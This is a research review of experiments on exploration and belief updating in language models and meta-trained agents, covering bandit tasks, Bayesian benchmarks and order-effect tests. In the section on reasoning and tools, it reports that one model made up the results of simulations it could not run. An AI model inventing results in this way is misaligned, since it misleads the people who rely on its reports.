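### Language models that stick with one arm

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models that are now old, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, choose repeatedly between two planets that sometimes yield gold. The models saw their earlier choices and results and answered with a single letter, X or Y, so they couldn't reason first. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 choices in every condition. The researchers created four levels of randomness in the models' output by varying two settings, temperature and top-p.

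In one condition, both planets paid off 25% of the time. In the other, X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%. The table shows the results with the least random setting.

| Model | Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | Equal planets: switches after a failure | Unequal planets: choices of the better one | Unequal planets: switches after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 95% | 2% |
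| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 3% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 96% | 10% |

The models almost always chose X first. When the planets were equal, they then settled on X in some runs and on Y in others. People in an earlier experiment split their choices about evenly.

The better planet was always X, so a model that ignored its results and always answered X would have earned 75 rewards on average, slightly more than any of the three models earned. The models did respond to rewards. Gemini, for example, chose X 61% of the time when the planets were equal and 98% of the time when X was better. But making Y the better planet in half of the runs would have shown how well the models overcome their first preference.

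More randomness didn't produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini chose the better planet only 65% of the time, and its average reward fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which would directly account for fewer than two of the lost rewards.

The researchers fitted a fixed-step learner that keeps a separate value V for each planet and chooses by the logit model:

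$$P(\text{choose }Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,[V(Y)-V(X)]}}$$

A larger k makes the agent more likely to pick the planet with the higher value. Typical step sizes ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and from 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The estimates of k were almost 5, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, except for Gemini at its most random setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

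However, the fitted model can't reproduce how rarely the language models switched. In a run that stays on X when both planets give a reward 25% of the time, X's value averages about 0.25 and Y's can't fall below zero. With k = 5, the fitted model would choose X at most 78% of the time on average. Switching only 3% of the time would require a k of about 14. The language models may tend to repeat their last answer, whatever its value, which is one of the extensions Wang and colleagues suggest testing.

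These results are mainly about how agents choose. A coherent agent that expected an untried planet to yield a reward 10% of the time would have good reason to stay on one that yielded a reward 25% of the time, even after many failures. An agent might also form expectations from the arms' names, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that such expectations bias how language models explore. The step size is relevant to updating, but its estimate depends on the choice rule, and Wang and colleagues did not fit a Bayesian learner for comparison.

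### Separating errors in updating from errors in choice

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a task that measures the two kinds of error separately. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. Only the final answer counts, so the agent never has to give up a reward to gather evidence.

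An ideal agent finds the biased button in 67.8% of games, and guessing would find it in 25%. The human participants averaged about 61%, similar to the best language models. The researchers divided each agent's shortfall into two parts by calculating how often an ideal Bayesian would have found the button from the evidence the agent collected. The gap between the ideal agent's success rate and this Bayesian's measures how much the agent lost by choosing its presses badly, and the rest of the shortfall measures how much it lost by using the evidence badly.

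Across eight models, longer reasoning cut the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor choice of presses by 3.0. With longer reasoning, several models used evidence at least as well as people, but every model still chose its presses less well than people did.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of memory in which the weight of evidence depends on when it arrived. If its parameter β is positive, evidence that is k rounds old has weight

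$$e^{-\beta k}$$

With β = 0.7, for example, evidence loses half its weight each round. A negative β gives the most weight to the earliest evidence, and a Bayesian has β = 0. Fitting β can therefore reveal order effects in an ordinary log, but only effects of roughly this shape.

#### Updates that shrink over a long game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measured how models updated their beliefs after each round of a game. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games with two actions against an opponent of one of two types. The types differed in how often they chose each action, and the prompt gave the frequencies for both types. If one type chooses action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, regardless of the round.

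The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to read their beliefs about the opponent's type. Over 800 games, they compared each change in the log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The correlation started high but fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. For Llama, the slope was close to 1 in early rounds but later fell below 1, which means its updates became too small. With a slope of 0.5, each A that should double the odds would multiply them by only 1.4.

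Random errors in the classifiers' readings would lower the correlation but not the slope, so the slope is the better evidence that updating changed. If later evidence counts for less, the same actions in a different order will lead to different beliefs, and the model will fail the symmetry test.

A coherent agent could also produce this pattern if it thought the opponent might change. The study's standard prompt for these games says that players may adapt their strategies over time. An agent that believed this would give less weight to older evidence, which would move its belief back towards even odds each round. Once it had a good idea of the opponent's type, this shift would cancel part of each confirming update, and the measured slope would fall below 1.

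The study also found that in about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to the beliefs read from its internal activity than it did with its actual choices. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. An observer who assumed that Llama always played the best response to its beliefs would therefore have underestimated what it had learned.

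#### Updating with reasoning and tools

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, by Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), compares language models with two ideal Bayesians. In its main task, a model must work out which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to. In each of six rounds, the model chooses one of six kinds of experiment and states its beliefs after seeing the result. The prompt gives the prior and describes how each class affects the results.

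The "passive" Bayesian updates on the results of the experiments that the model chose, so any difference between their beliefs is an error in updating. The "active" Bayesian also chooses its own experiments. If p is the probability given to the true class, the model's total shortfall is

$$p_{\text{active}}-p_{\text{model}}=(p_{\text{active}}-p_{\text{passive}})+(p_{\text{passive}}-p_{\text{model}})$$

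On average, the first part is the loss from choosing worse experiments and the second is the loss from poor updating. The paper reports the total but measures updating errors on a different scale, the divergence between the two sets of beliefs, so we can't tell from the results how large each part is. The divergence also penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a model rules out a class to which the passive Bayesian gives 50%, that adds about 6.6 to the divergence, so a few such answers can make up most of an average.

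Each model completed 40 runs. Without reasoning, all five models tested ended with a total shortfall of at least 30 percentage points. With reasoning, the three newer models calculated the posteriors almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B matched the active Bayesian, so it must have chosen its experiments well too. In a harder version, where the posterior has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations that it couldn't run. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the active Bayesian.

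Like Mu and colleagues' bingo-cage task, the protein task tests whether a model can calculate the one correct posterior from a given prior. A second task, 20 Questions, comes closer to testing coherence because Filbry and colleagues built the Bayesian comparison from the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. When Gemma 4 31B used reasoning, its beliefs stayed mostly consistent with those judgements for up to ten questions.

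They also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating exceeding various thresholds. Answers given in separate conversations usually violated the rules of probability in more than half of the cases. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did so in 10% of cases and Gemma's in one of 30. A symmetry test compares answers from separate conversations, so this inconsistency is another reason to average over many runs.

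#### Poor choices by newer models

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested newer models on a search task that allowed 60 noisy measurements. In each round, a model could measure new candidates or repeat earlier measurements to check them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% of its measurements for repeats, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, Opus 4.7 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. On the artificial data set, all five ended with a worse candidate than a simple scripted strategy did, which used 24% for repeats.

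The three models that repeated most seem to have done so because they had trouble thinking of new things to try, not because they misjudged the evidence. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, but a running summary of their measurements changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Even when the measurements were exact, the models still used at least half of their budget on repeats. Simple strategies also beat language models in *Failing to Explore* (2026), where a small model often settled on the first good region it found.

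### Agents trained on bandit problems

Other researchers train agents on large numbers of bandit problems so they can learn to solve a new one without further training. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained this way earned more on two-armed problems than Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound algorithm. It did slightly worse than the Gittins index, a method that gives each arm a single score and is Bayes-optimal when the arms are independent.

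*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that meta-trained networks performed almost exactly as well as the Bayes-optimal agent. The researchers compared the two agents' forecasts directly in prediction tasks, but compared their rewards in bandit problems, where several policies can be optimal. A network could therefore match the Bayes-optimal agent's rewards without making the same choices.

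They also looked for a Bayesian calculation inside the networks. In a two-armed bandit where each pull succeeds or fails, a Bayesian agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm. The researchers trained a second network to translate between these counts and the first network's memory, and found that the Bayesian agent and the first network could each approximately simulate the other. This is stronger evidence of Bayesian learning than similar rewards, although for bandit problems the researchers again judged the simulated choices by the rewards those choices earned.

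Later work shows why earnings are a poor guide to whether an agent updates its beliefs coherently. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained to imitate an upper-confidence-bound algorithm often earned more than the algorithm did, even though they could abandon an arm too early after a few bad results.

#### The closest study to a symmetry test

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the order of a bandit history affects a trained agent. The agent is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network trained to predict the best arm from a history. With unlimited training data and a powerful enough network, DPT should behave like Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best.

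The researchers took 5,000 bandit problems, each with a history, and compared DPT's choice probabilities before and after sorting the action-reward pairs from the lowest reward to the highest. A Bayesian who thinks the arms are stable should give identical probabilities in both cases. DPT failed this test on three kinds of bandit problem and with histories of 25 to 500 rounds, whether or not it had collected the history itself. The probability of such a large average difference arising by chance was always below 10⁻¹⁷.

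Even small order effects can produce p-values this low. With 5,000 problems, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹² if an arm's probability changed on average by only a tenth of the standard deviation of the changes.

The test can also miss large order effects, because it averages the changes for each arm over all the problems. Suppose a halfway learner has no favourite arm and the set of problems is symmetric between arms. Sorting a history may greatly change the learner's choice, but the choice will shift towards each arm as often as away from it, so the average change for each arm is zero. The test can detect only order effects that favour particular arms.

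Chen and colleagues then built a version of DPT that can't detect the order of its history, so it passed the sorting test automatically, like the algorithms that only count successes and failures. But it failed when they replaced each arm's rewards with different ones that had the same average. This second test assumes that the agent knows how noisy the rewards are. A coherent agent that didn't know could reasonably treat rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 differently from rewards of 0 and 1, so failing this test doesn't prove that an agent is incoherent.

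They also tested the martingale property on two variants of DPT that predict rewards as well as actions. They had each variant extend a history with its own predictions, then checked whether its choice probabilities stayed the same on average. The variant that learns to predict the best arm and that arm's reward failed every time. An exact Bayesian trained in the same way would fail too, because an arm's expected reward is higher if we assume it is the best arm. For example, after one success on A, a Bayesian with independent uniform priors for two arms gives A a 66.7% chance of being better. After extending the history by one round in this way, that probability would average 65.3%.

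The other variant predicts the next action and reward in an ordinary history, which avoids this problem. It failed all but two of its tests, so its results are better evidence against Bayesian learning. However, all the continuations in each test started from a single history.

No published study appears to have run the full symmetry test on an agent's choices. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they compared each history with only one reordering and looked only at the agent's next choice. They did not test whether an agent assigns the same probability to a history and its permutations. DPT's outputs don't include those probabilities, because it predicts the best arm, not the arms' rewards. An experimenter would have to infer them from DPT's choices between arms and lotteries, but its training included no lotteries.
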